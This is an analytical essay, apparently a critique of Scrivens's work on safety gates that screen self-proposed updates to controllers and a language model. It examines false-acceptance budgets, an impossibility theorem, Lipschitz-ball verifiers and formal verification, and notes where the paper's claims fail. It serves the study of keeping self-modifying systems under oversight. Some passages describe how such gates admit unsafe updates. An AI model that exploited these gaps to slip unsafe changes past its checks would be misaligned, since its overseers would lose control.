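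Neither condition measures how large the risk is. In Scrivens's experiment, the retrained gate's false acceptance rates added up to 13.5 before it began rejecting everything. If 81% of proposals were unsafe, that is about 11 unsafe acceptances. The gate would still satisfy the bounded-risk condition if it kept rejecting everything, because its total would stay at 13.5. A gate with a false acceptance rate of 0.01/n at step n fails the condition because its total grows without limit, but that total is only 0.14 after a million proposals. The second gate carries far less risk in almost any real deployment.

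### How a low δ limits TPR

Scrivens's theorem states that no classifier can meet both conditions if δ shrinks at least as fast as c/nᵖ, for some constant c and some p above 1, and if safe and unsafe proposals overlap in a certain way. The proof bounds TPR at each step and then adds up the bounds.

Let the likelihood ratio L(z) be how many times more likely the feature value z is among safe proposals than among unsafe ones. Multiplying by L converts an average over unsafe proposals into an average over safe ones, so TPR is the average of L over unsafe proposals, counting L as zero wherever the gate rejects. If L never exceeded 50, TPR could be at most 50 × δ.

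L often has no upper limit, as with two normal distributions whose centres differ, so the proof uses Hölder's inequality. For non-negative quantities f and g, and any number α above 1,

average of f × g ≤ (average of f^α)^(1/α) × (average of g^(α/(α−1)))^((α−1)/α)

All the averages here are over unsafe proposals. Let f be L, and let g be 1 where the gate accepts and 0 where it rejects. The left side is then TPR. Raising g to a power changes nothing, since it is always 0 or 1, so its average is δ. Writing C for the factor that contains L, and β for (α − 1)/α, gives

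TPR ≤ C × δ^β

C depends on the proposals and the features but not on the gate, so this limit applies to every classifier that uses those features. The limit fails if some safe proposals have feature values that no unsafe proposal has, because an average over unsafe proposals then leaves out those values. With raw weights and a deterministic oracle, every safe proposal has such values, as explained earlier.

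If δ at step n is at most c/nᵖ, then TPR at that step is at most C × c^β / n^(pβ). The sum of these bounds over all steps is finite when pβ > 1, or equivalently when α > p/(p − 1), so the theorem requires C to be finite for some α in that range. For two normal distributions of equal spread, C is finite for every α.

Suppose, for example, that the scores of the two classes are normally distributed, with means one standard deviation apart, and δ is 0.01/n². With α = 3, β is 2/3 and C is about 2.72, so the TPRs add up to at most 0.45. For the best possible gate they add up to about 0.25, which is the average number of controllers it would accept in an endless run even if every proposal were safe.

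The theory paper has an error in its extension to proposals whose distributions change over time. It gives the condition on p as p > α, but the algebra gives p > α/(α − 1), and the two agree only when α is 2. For example, if α is 1.5 and p is 2, the stated condition is met, but pβ is 2/3, so the limits on TPR add up to infinity and the extension does not rule out a gate that meets both conditions.

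### Schedules and features that escape the theorem

Scrivens writes that power-law schedules "subsume all practically relevant risk budgets". The theory paper itself concedes that the impossibility does not hold for some schedules that shrink more slowly but still have a finite total. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses one of these for software agents that propose edits to themselves. The allowed error at step k is

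δ₀ / (Z × k × log²(k + 1))

where δ₀ is the total budget and Z is a constant that scales the sum. Sengupta's gate runs a new statistical test on each edit and is not a trained classifier, but the builder of a learned gate could lower its δ on the same schedule.

With normally distributed scores, a gate on this schedule would meet both of Scrivens's conditions however small the separation between the classes, because the false acceptance rates add up to δ₀ while the best attainable TPRs add up to infinity. But the practical gain is small. With a budget of 1 and the class means one standard deviation apart, the TPRs add up to about 4 after 500 proposals and about 7 after a million. The first proposal uses 61% of the budget.

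With some overlapping features, the false acceptance rates can have a finite sum while the TPRs have an infinite one, even if δ follows a power law. Suppose the classifier's input is a single score between 0 and 1. Unsafe proposals are spread evenly over this range, while safe ones cluster near zero, with a share √t of them below any value t. A gate that accepts scores below t then has a false acceptance rate δ of t and a TPR of √t. If δ is 0.01/n^1.5 at the nth decision, the false acceptance rates add up to about 0.026. The TPR is 0.1/n^0.75, which adds up to infinity.

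The theorem is correct, because it requires a finite C for some α above 3, and here C is infinite once α reaches 2. But the example shows that proving the impossibility requires a limit on how often the likelihood ratio becomes large, in addition to overlap and a power-law schedule.

Other features make the limit tighter than Scrivens's. If L never exceeds M, the TPRs add up to at most M × B on any schedule and over any number of steps. Suppose half of all proposals are unsafe, and even the most promising region of feature space contains 1% unsafe controllers. L is then at most 99, so with a budget of 0.1 the TPRs add up to at most 9.9. Wu and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated statistical tests, but they point out that their limit can be too loose to use. For tests on up to 512 observations of +1 or −1, it is the budget multiplied by 2⁵¹².

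A builder who wants to know which case applies has to measure how TPR falls as δ approaches zero.

### The ceiling for a fixed number of proposals

The theorem places no limit on a run of fixed length. Any 500 false acceptance rates fit under c/nᵖ if c is large enough, and the gate can reject everything afterwards. For a fixed N, Scrivens instead relies on the ceiling U* from the synthetic test, which has the general form

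U*(N, B) = N × TPR(B/N)

where TPR(δ) is the highest TPR that any classifier on the given features can reach at that δ.

The best gate accepts the most promising feature values first, so each further increase in δ adds less TPR than the one before. The derivation depends on this property. Moving some of the budget from a step with a high δ to one with a low δ therefore raises the total TPR or leaves it unchanged, so the best plan gives every step the same δ, B/N.

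For normally distributed scores with a separation of 2, N = 500 and B = 1, this gives an expected 500 × 19% = 95 safe acceptances if every proposal were safe, the same figure as earlier.

The ceiling rises slowly with N when the classes are close together, but much faster when they are further apart. These values are for a budget of 1:

| Proposals N | Separation 1 | Separation 2 | Separation 4 |
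|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 37 | 95 |
| 10,000 | 33 | 430 | 6,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 87 | 2,900 | 226,000 |

Scrivens proves that the ceiling eventually grows more slowly than any power of N, but only for normal distributions. The abstract presents this as a universal bound. In the square-root example above, the ceiling is √(N × B), which grows as a power of N and reaches 1,000 after a million proposals. If L has an upper limit M, the ceiling never exceeds M × B. The formula for U* applies in all three cases, but how fast U* grows depends on the features.

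The upper limits in Scrivens's table for a budget of 0.01 also do not fit the slow growth. They are 1.2, 3.9 and 12.4 for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 proposals, so they grow roughly with the square root of the number of proposals. They appear to come from a looser bound, based on Hölder's inequality, that Scrivens uses elsewhere. They are valid, but they make classifiers look better than the exact formula would.

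### Allowing for the unsafe share

The total δ equals the expected number of unsafe acceptances only if every proposal is unsafe, and the total TPR equals the expected number of safe acceptances only if every proposal is safe. These conditions cannot both be true, so to get the expected numbers the builder has to multiply the total δ by q, the probability that a proposal is unsafe, and the total TPR by 1 − q.

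Ignoring q makes the budget stricter than it appears, especially when unsafe proposals are rare. The next table compares limiting the sum of the δs to 1 with limiting the expected number of unsafe acceptances to 1, using the same example with 500 proposals and a separation of 2.

| Unsafe share q | Total δ of 1: unsafe accepted | Total δ of 1: safe accepted | One unsafe acceptance: δ allowed | One unsafe acceptance: safe accepted |
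|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 90 | 4% | 284 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 47 | 0.4% | 64 |
| 81% | 0.81 | 18 | 0.25% | 20 |

If only 5% of proposals are unsafe, a builder who can tolerate one unsafe controller on average could use a δ of 4%, twenty times what Scrivens's budget allows. The gate would then accept about three times as many safe controllers. When 81% of proposals are unsafe, as on the point-mass task, the difference is small.

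Adding up the δs is still sensible if the builder doesn't know q, because it covers the worst case, in which every proposal is unsafe. It also covers a q that rises during the run. For example, if an unsafe controller gets through and becomes the parent, most of the proposals near it may be unsafe too.

### Risk that grows because the threshold is fixed

Scrivens describes the experiments as confirming the theorem, but the theorem covers only gates whose δ shrinks. The point-mass baselines in those experiments kept δ constant, so their totals would have grown whether or not the classes overlapped.

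The synthetic data make this clear, because the best possible TPR at any δ is known there. Scrivens reports the δ and TPR of the best classifier at each separation:

| Separation | Reported δ | Reported TPR | Best possible TPR at that δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41.8% | 54.7% | 61.5% |
| 1.0 | 28.4% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| 1.5 | 22.0% | 77.8% | 76.7% |
| 2.0 | 18.5% | 86.4% | 86.5% |

At separations of 1.0 and above, the reported TPR is within about 1.3 percentage points of the best possible. (One value is slightly above the best possible, but within sampling error.) These classifiers had almost nothing left to learn from the features and failed only because their thresholds were far too low for the budget. At a separation of 2.0, a δ of 18.5% adds up to 92.5 over 500 steps, while the ceiling in Scrivens's table assumes a budget of 1. The same classifier's TPRs add up to 432, well above the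 ceiling of 95, because its total risk was more than 90 times the budget.

Raising the threshold until δ was 0.2% would have made the comparison fair. A classifier that close to the best possible rule could then have reached a total TPR near 95. Testing the theorem itself would require raising the threshold during the run so that δ followed a schedule such as c/n², and recording how quickly the total TPR levelled off.

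### Fixing the horizon and the budget first

A builder who decides on the length of the run in advance can avoid most of these difficulties. The calculation goes in this order:

1. Choose the number of proposals N that the gate will judge, counting the ones it rejects.
2. Choose R, the expected number of unsafe acceptances to tolerate over the whole run. An R of 0.05 keeps the chance of even one at or below 5%.
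3. Estimate q from labelled proposals, using a high estimate, or 1 if it could change. The required δ is R/(N × q).
4. Set the threshold for that δ on held-out unsafe controllers, and measure TPR at that threshold on safe ones.
5. Multiply TPR by N × (1 − q) to get the expected number of safe controllers accepted, and decide whether the gate is still useful.

For 1,000 proposals, with R = 0.05 and q = 0.5, the required δ is 0.0001, as in the earlier example. If the scores are normally distributed, the separation between the classes determines how well the gate can perform at this δ.

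| Separation | TPR at a δ of 0.0001 | Accepted out of 500 safe proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3% | 21 |
| 3 | 24% | 118 |
| 4 | 61% | 305 |

With a separation of 1, the gate is useless. Better features could increase the separation and so raise TPR. A shorter run also raises TPR, because it allows a higher δ at each step. With 100 proposals instead of 1,000, the required δ is 0.001, and TPR at a separation of 2 rises from 4.3% to about 14%.

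Leaving the length of the run open also lowers TPR, because the builder must reserve part of the error budget for steps that may never happen. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the budget evenly when the number of tests is known and using a shrinking schedule when it isn't. One of their schedules allows an error of B/[k(k + 1)] on test k, where B is the total budget, so the first test uses half of the budget and the first ten use 91%. For a budget of 5% and 40 tests, an even split allows 0.125% per test, while the schedule allows 0.003% on the last one.

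They calculated how often a test based on 512 observations of +1 or −1 would accept a real improvement with an average score of 0.10. At the level the schedule allows for the tenth test, even the best possible test would accept the improvement only 15% of the time, and at the fortieth only 4%. With an even split across the 40 tests, the chance would be about 22% each time. If all 40 proposals were improvements of this size, an even split would accept about nine of them and the schedule about five.

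The budget covers only the run the builder set it for. If the builder puts another 1,000 proposals through the gate after the first 1,000, with the same δ, the expected number of unsafe acceptances doubles to 0.1. Wu and colleagues therefore require a permanent record of the budget already used, including by failed and interrupted tests, so that restarting the program cannot reset the budget.

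## When to test the controller directly

Showing that a gate's δ is low enough usually takes more oracle calls than checking every proposal, so a builder should compare the gate with the alternatives. The builder can run the oracle on every proposal, use the gate only to choose which proposals the oracle checks, or replace the classifier with a rule that comes with a proof.

### Checking every proposal

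At 410 milliseconds per oracle call, checking 200 proposals takes about 82 seconds. Direct checks accept every safe controller and reject every unsafe one, within the limits of the oracle's accuracy. Scrivens labelled 1,000 controllers to train the larger set of classifiers, using five times as many oracle calls as 200 direct checks. A gate can save calls only if it screens many more proposals than the number of controllers labelled to train it.

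A builder can speed up direct checks by testing proposals from the same parent in parallel, since they do not depend on each other. Stopping each check at the first collision also saves time. Suppose 20% of proposals are safe and unsafe controllers collide in 20% of their runs. With early stopping, the oracle rejects an unsafe controller after about 4.5 of its 15 runs on average. Finding one safe controller then takes about 0.9 seconds, compared with 2.05 seconds if every check runs to the end.

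### Letting the gate choose what the oracle checks

A gate can also act as a first filter, with the oracle testing everything the gate accepts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 proposals are safe, and the gate has a δ of 26% and a TPR of 33%, which are the deep MLP's rates if its totals are summed rates. The gate accepts 208 unsafe and 66 safe controllers. The oracle then tests all 274, which is about 4.2 tests per safe controller found, compared with 5 without the gate. No unsafe controller gets past the oracle, but the gate discards 134 safe ones.

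In general,

oracle calls per safe controller found = 1 + (q / (1 − q)) × (δ / TPR)

so the saving depends on the ratio of δ to TPR. A gate with a high δ can still be useful here if its TPR is much higher. The table applies the formula to the same 1,000 proposals, using the deep MLP's rates and those of the best classifiers in the synthetic test.

| Gate | Oracle calls | Safe controllers found | Calls per safe controller |
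|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 |
| Deep MLP | 274 | 66 | 4.2 |
| Synthetic data, separation 1 | 358 | 131 | 2.7 |
| Synthetic data, separation 2 | 321 | 173 | 1.9 |

All three gates fail the two conditions for an endless run, yet the last gate would save more than 60% of the calls per safe controller. The deep MLP saves so few calls that it would need about 18,000 proposals to make up for the calls used on its 1,000 training labels, unless the labelled controllers were themselves candidates for use. Stopping at the first collision saves more calls and needs no training.

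If proposals take almost no effort to generate, the builder can raise the threshold. With normally distributed scores and a separation of 1, a δ of 1% gives a TPR of about 9%. The builder then needs only 1.4 oracle calls per safe controller, but has to run the gate on about 54 proposals to find each one.

With this arrangement, a gate used on unfamiliar proposals wastes oracle calls or discards good controllers, but it doesn't put unsafe ones into service. Physical tests are an exception, because the test itself can do damage. At the deep MLP's rates, 76% of the tests would run an unsafe controller on the machine, compared with 80% without a gate.

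### Partial and full simulation

The three gates that Scrivens borrowed from safe reinforcement learning fall between a classifier and direct testing. Constrained policy optimisation limits the average amount of constraint violation. The Lyapunov gate checks that an energy-like quantity does not grow too much during a run. The safety shield rejects a controller if it violates a constraint in simulation. The totals given earlier for these gates came from partial simulation. The totals over 200 steps with full simulation were as follows.

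| Gate | False acceptances | True acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0 | 37 |
| Lyapunov function | 52 | 37 |
| Safety shield | 0 | 78 |
| Ball verifier | 0 | 0 |

The shield and the gate based on constrained policy optimisation made no false acceptances because, as Scrivens notes, they effectively ran the oracle. The Lyapunov gate still accepted unsafe controllers, probably because its rule differs from the oracle's definition of "safe". More simulation does not remove that difference.

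The difference between the partial and full totals is a poor guide to how much the extra simulation helps. A shield that rejects only controllers that violate a constraint should accept every safe one. If the totals are counts, 73% of proposed controllers were safe in the partial run and 39% in the full run, so the two runs tested different mixes of safe and unsafe controllers.

### How the ball verifier works

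The ball verifier starts from a controller θ₀ that has passed on a fixed list of scenarios. Its safety margin m is the shortest distance between its path and any obstacle, at any time in any of those scenarios. A Lipschitz constant L limits how far the path can move when the weights change. In every scenario and at every time,

distance between the paths of θ and θ₀ ≤ L × ‖θ − θ₀‖

where ‖θ − θ₀‖ is the length of the change in the weights. If this length is below the radius r = m/L, the path moves by less than L × r, which equals m. The original path was at least m from every obstacle, so the new path cannot reach one.

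The two-weight system is an example of how to calculate a radius. A controller in this system multiplies the distance by 1.2 − w₁w₂ at every step and is safe while this factor is between −1 and 1. The factor is 0.2 for the controller (1, 1), so any change smaller than 0.8 keeps it in the safe range. Its steepest slope at any point equals the length of the weight vector there, which is 1.41 at (1, 1) and at most 1.41 + r inside a ball of radius r around it. The factor therefore changes by at most r × (1.41 + r) inside the ball, and setting this equal to 0.8 gives r = 0.43. The nearest unsafe controller is 0.68 away, so the ball is smaller than it could be. If the proposals' weights are spread evenly between −2 and 2, the ball contains about 11% of the safe controllers and none of the unsafe ones.

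The point-mass ball has a radius of 0.0073. Scrivens chose its centre by searching 5,000 random controllers for the one with the widest margin. The gate then checked 500 proposals with σ = 0.00033. It accepted all 500, and all were safe. Each check took about 0.01 milliseconds, because it only measures a distance.

### Comparing the ball with the classifiers

The ball's perfect record comes from steps about 30 times smaller than the smallest ones the classifiers were tested on. The smallest classifier steps were about 21 times the ball's radius, and the last row of the table above shows that the ball accepts nothing at that size. On HalfCheetah, where σ was 0.079, a typical step is about nine times the ball's radius of 0.375.

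The 500 small steps also included no unsafe controllers, so a gate that accepted everything would have had the same record. The run therefore does not measure δ. The claim that δ is zero depends entirely on the proof, which depends on L.

The time saved is also smaller than the check time suggests. Scrivens estimated L for this ball by simulating 300 altered controllers. If each simulation took as long as an oracle call, building the ball and checking its centre took about as long as 301 calls, compared with 500 for testing every proposal directly. The saving grows if the same ball is used for thousands of proposals.

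### Estimated and calculated constants

To estimate L, Scrivens made 250 random changes to the weights and 50 changes along single axes, then multiplied the largest observed slope by 2.5. This can miss the direction with the steepest slope. Suppose the path responds to only one direction in the 240-dimensional weight space. The largest slope among 250 random directions would typically be about a fifth of the true slope, so multiplying it by 2.5 would give only about half the true value. The single-axis changes help mainly if a few weights dominate.

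Testing 200 random controllers inside the ball has the same weakness. If all 200 are safe, the zero-failure rule supports the claim that fewer than 1.5% of such random controllers are unsafe. The results give little evidence about the controllers an optimiser would reach by moving in a chosen direction.

This mattered in a harder version of the Reacher task, where Scrivens added obstacles and proposed changes along the direction that increased reward fastest. One of five seeds produced 6 false acceptances in 400 checks. A valid L and a correctly measured margin would have prevented all of them, so the estimate of L was probably too low. The paper reports no errors in the other four seeds, but its mean of 1.4 and standard deviation of 2.6 fit six false acceptances in one seed and one in another.

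For controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens also calculated L analytically and calls the resulting guarantee unconditional. All the sampled controllers inside the balls were safe at every size.

| Parameters | L from sampling | L from calculation | Radius from sampling | Radius from calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 7.6 | 54 | 0.063 | 0.0090 |
| 240 | 11 | 141 | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
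| 2,688 | 9.1 | 1,849 | 0.035 | 0.00017 |
| 17,408 | 8.5 | 6,533 | 0.024 | 0.00003 |

The calculated radii are between 7 and about 770 times smaller than the sampled radii. Some of this gap comes from caution in the calculation, and some may come from underestimation by sampling. The step sizes Scrivens recommends match the sampled radii. At 240 parameters, a recommended step is about 13 times the calculated radius, so practically all such steps would fall outside the calculated ball, which has the stronger guarantee.

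The calculation tracks how a small change in each weight builds up along the controller's path. This gives the slope at the centre of the ball, but the slope can be steeper elsewhere, as in the two-weight example. Scrivens does not explain how the calculation covers the rest of the ball. A cruder formula, based on Grönwall's inequality, gives an L that grows exponentially with the length of the run. For 240 parameters, L is 3,227, so the margin of 0.326 would give a radius of only 0.0001.

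### Moving the ball

Scrivens calls the procedure described earlier, which centres a new ball on each new parent, "ball chaining". On the point-mass task, ten successive balls improved performance by about 10%. In the run reported in detail, the controller ended 0.12 from where it started, less than one typical step in the classifier experiments. The margin fell from 0.357 to 0.050, since a controller can often improve by passing closer to obstacles.

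On the ordinary Reacher task, "safe" means a mean reward of at least −20, so raising the reward increases the margin by definition. The margin grew on this task, and Scrivens concludes from that growth that improvement made the system safer. With obstacles added, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and progress nearly stopped after five balls.

Each new ball also needs a new L. With 50 proposals per ball, estimating L from 300 altered controllers would take about six times as many simulations as checking the proposals directly.

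Changing fewer parameters can give a larger radius. When only the 12 time constants of the point-mass controller may change, Scrivens reports a radius of 0.987, which is 37 times the radius when all 240 parameters may change. With 12 parameters, a step with σ = 0.01 is about 0.035 long, well within the radius of 0.987.

The ball can also be used with the oracle. In a test on a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, the ball accepted 158 of 200 training steps and the oracle checked the other 42, at about 30 seconds each. Scrivens estimates this cut the checking time from 100 minutes to 21. In a second run with a stricter oracle, 20 of the 49 models it checked failed, and so did the final model. Either the run kept a model that the oracle had rejected, or the ball accepted one that would have failed.

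### Rules with a proof and rules without one

The ball accepts or rejects a controller by comparing one feature, the distance of its parameters from θ₀, with a threshold. This fits Scrivens's own definition of a classification gate, although Scrivens presents the ball as a different kind of gate and claims that no classifier can have a δ of zero while accepting any safe controllers. Any other rule that accepts some safe controllers and no unsafe ones escapes the impossibility theorem in the same way.

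It is therefore useful to distinguish classifiers by whether someone has proved that the whole accepted region is safe. A learned classifier can have such a proof. In the two-weight system, the formula for the safe region proves that the gate based on the action at x = 1 is correct, even if the builder found the gate's two limits by fitting labelled examples. Without the formula, test results would be the only evidence that the same gate is correct.

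The proved region can have a shape other than a ball. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) look for the largest connected region of parameters in which every model provably meets a given specification. The update can then come from any training method. If it falls outside the region, their method moves it to a point inside, whereas a gate would reject it.

*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, with a specification that lists which actions are unsafe in which states. Its proofs use interval bounds, which loosen as networks get deeper, limiting the size of the certified region. The guarantee covers only the original task, so a new task with new hazards needs its own specification.

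### Verifying one controller over many states

The ball's guarantee covers only the scenarios on its list, which for the point-mass controller were 100 start-target pairs. Scrivens replies that classifiers are limited too, because their error rates hold only for their training distribution. Reachability analysis needs no such list, because it calculates where a controller could take the system from every state in a region. It examines one controller at a time, so it would replace the oracle, not the gate.

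A simple method tracks upper and lower limits on each quantity. Suppose the two-weight controller (1, 1) starts between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1. Its action is then between −1.1 and −0.9, while 1.2x is between 1.08 and 1.32. Adding the limits puts the next position between −0.02 and 0.42. The true range is 0.18 to 0.22. The calculated range is wider because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x. Dividing the starting range into ten equal cells narrows the answer to between 0.16 and 0.24, but takes ten times the computation.

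Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021), in *Failing with Grace*, used such bounds while training controllers for a rectangular robot in two rooms joined by a corridor. They divided the robot's positions and headings into cells, calculated where the robot could end up one step after starting in each cell, and penalised any overlap with unsafe positions. If no overlap remained, every step from the safe set would end in the safe set, so the robot could never leave it.

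The method subdivided cells only where the bounds indicated a possible violation, so the three networks needed between 1,180 and 6,990 cells. A uniform division at the finest setting would have needed at least 14,000. After 50 rounds of retraining, the volume of possible violations had fallen by 84.6%, 54.4% and 30.9%. A gate that required a complete proof would still have rejected all three controllers, although some of the remaining violations may not be real and may appear only because the bounds are loose. The method also shows where violations are possible, which a pass-or-fail oracle does not.

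Probabilistic model checking computes the exact probability, up to a small numerical error, that a system with a finite number of states meets a requirement. It does this by combining the controller with a model of its surroundings. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) used it to test small neural networks whose weights a language model had written. In one task, a taxi on a five-by-five grid had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel.

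One taxi network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states but met the requirement with probability 1. After a repair raised that share to 98.4%, the probability fell to 0. The first network's mistakes were in states that didn't affect the requirement, but the repair introduced at least one mistake that did. A test result also applies only to the requirement tested. Six networks were written for two jobs, without the fuel rule. All six completed both jobs with probability 1, but two had no chance of completing a third job.

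The largest model that Gross tested had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two layers of 32 neurons. The point-mass robot has two position and two velocity components, so dividing each into 100 levels already gives 100 million states. The method also requires a controller without memory. The robot's controller is recurrent, so the model would have to include the activity of the controller's 12 hidden units as well.

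Verification can be hard even when the network is small, because the bounds must also cover the system it controls. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly splits the problem where the bounds are loosest. In the paper's standard benchmarks, most of the error that affected the bounds came from the model of the physical system. In one benchmark with a 500-neuron network, only 7 neurons could switch between active and inactive in the first pass, so splitting the network into cases did not help. The paper's experiments with camera images took 120 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

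*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists current challenges in verifying learned systems, including scale, the narrow range of properties that the tools can express, and the difficulty of building correct and useful models of the environment. For most controllers, formal verification is therefore more practical as an occasional check before deployment than as a test of every proposal.
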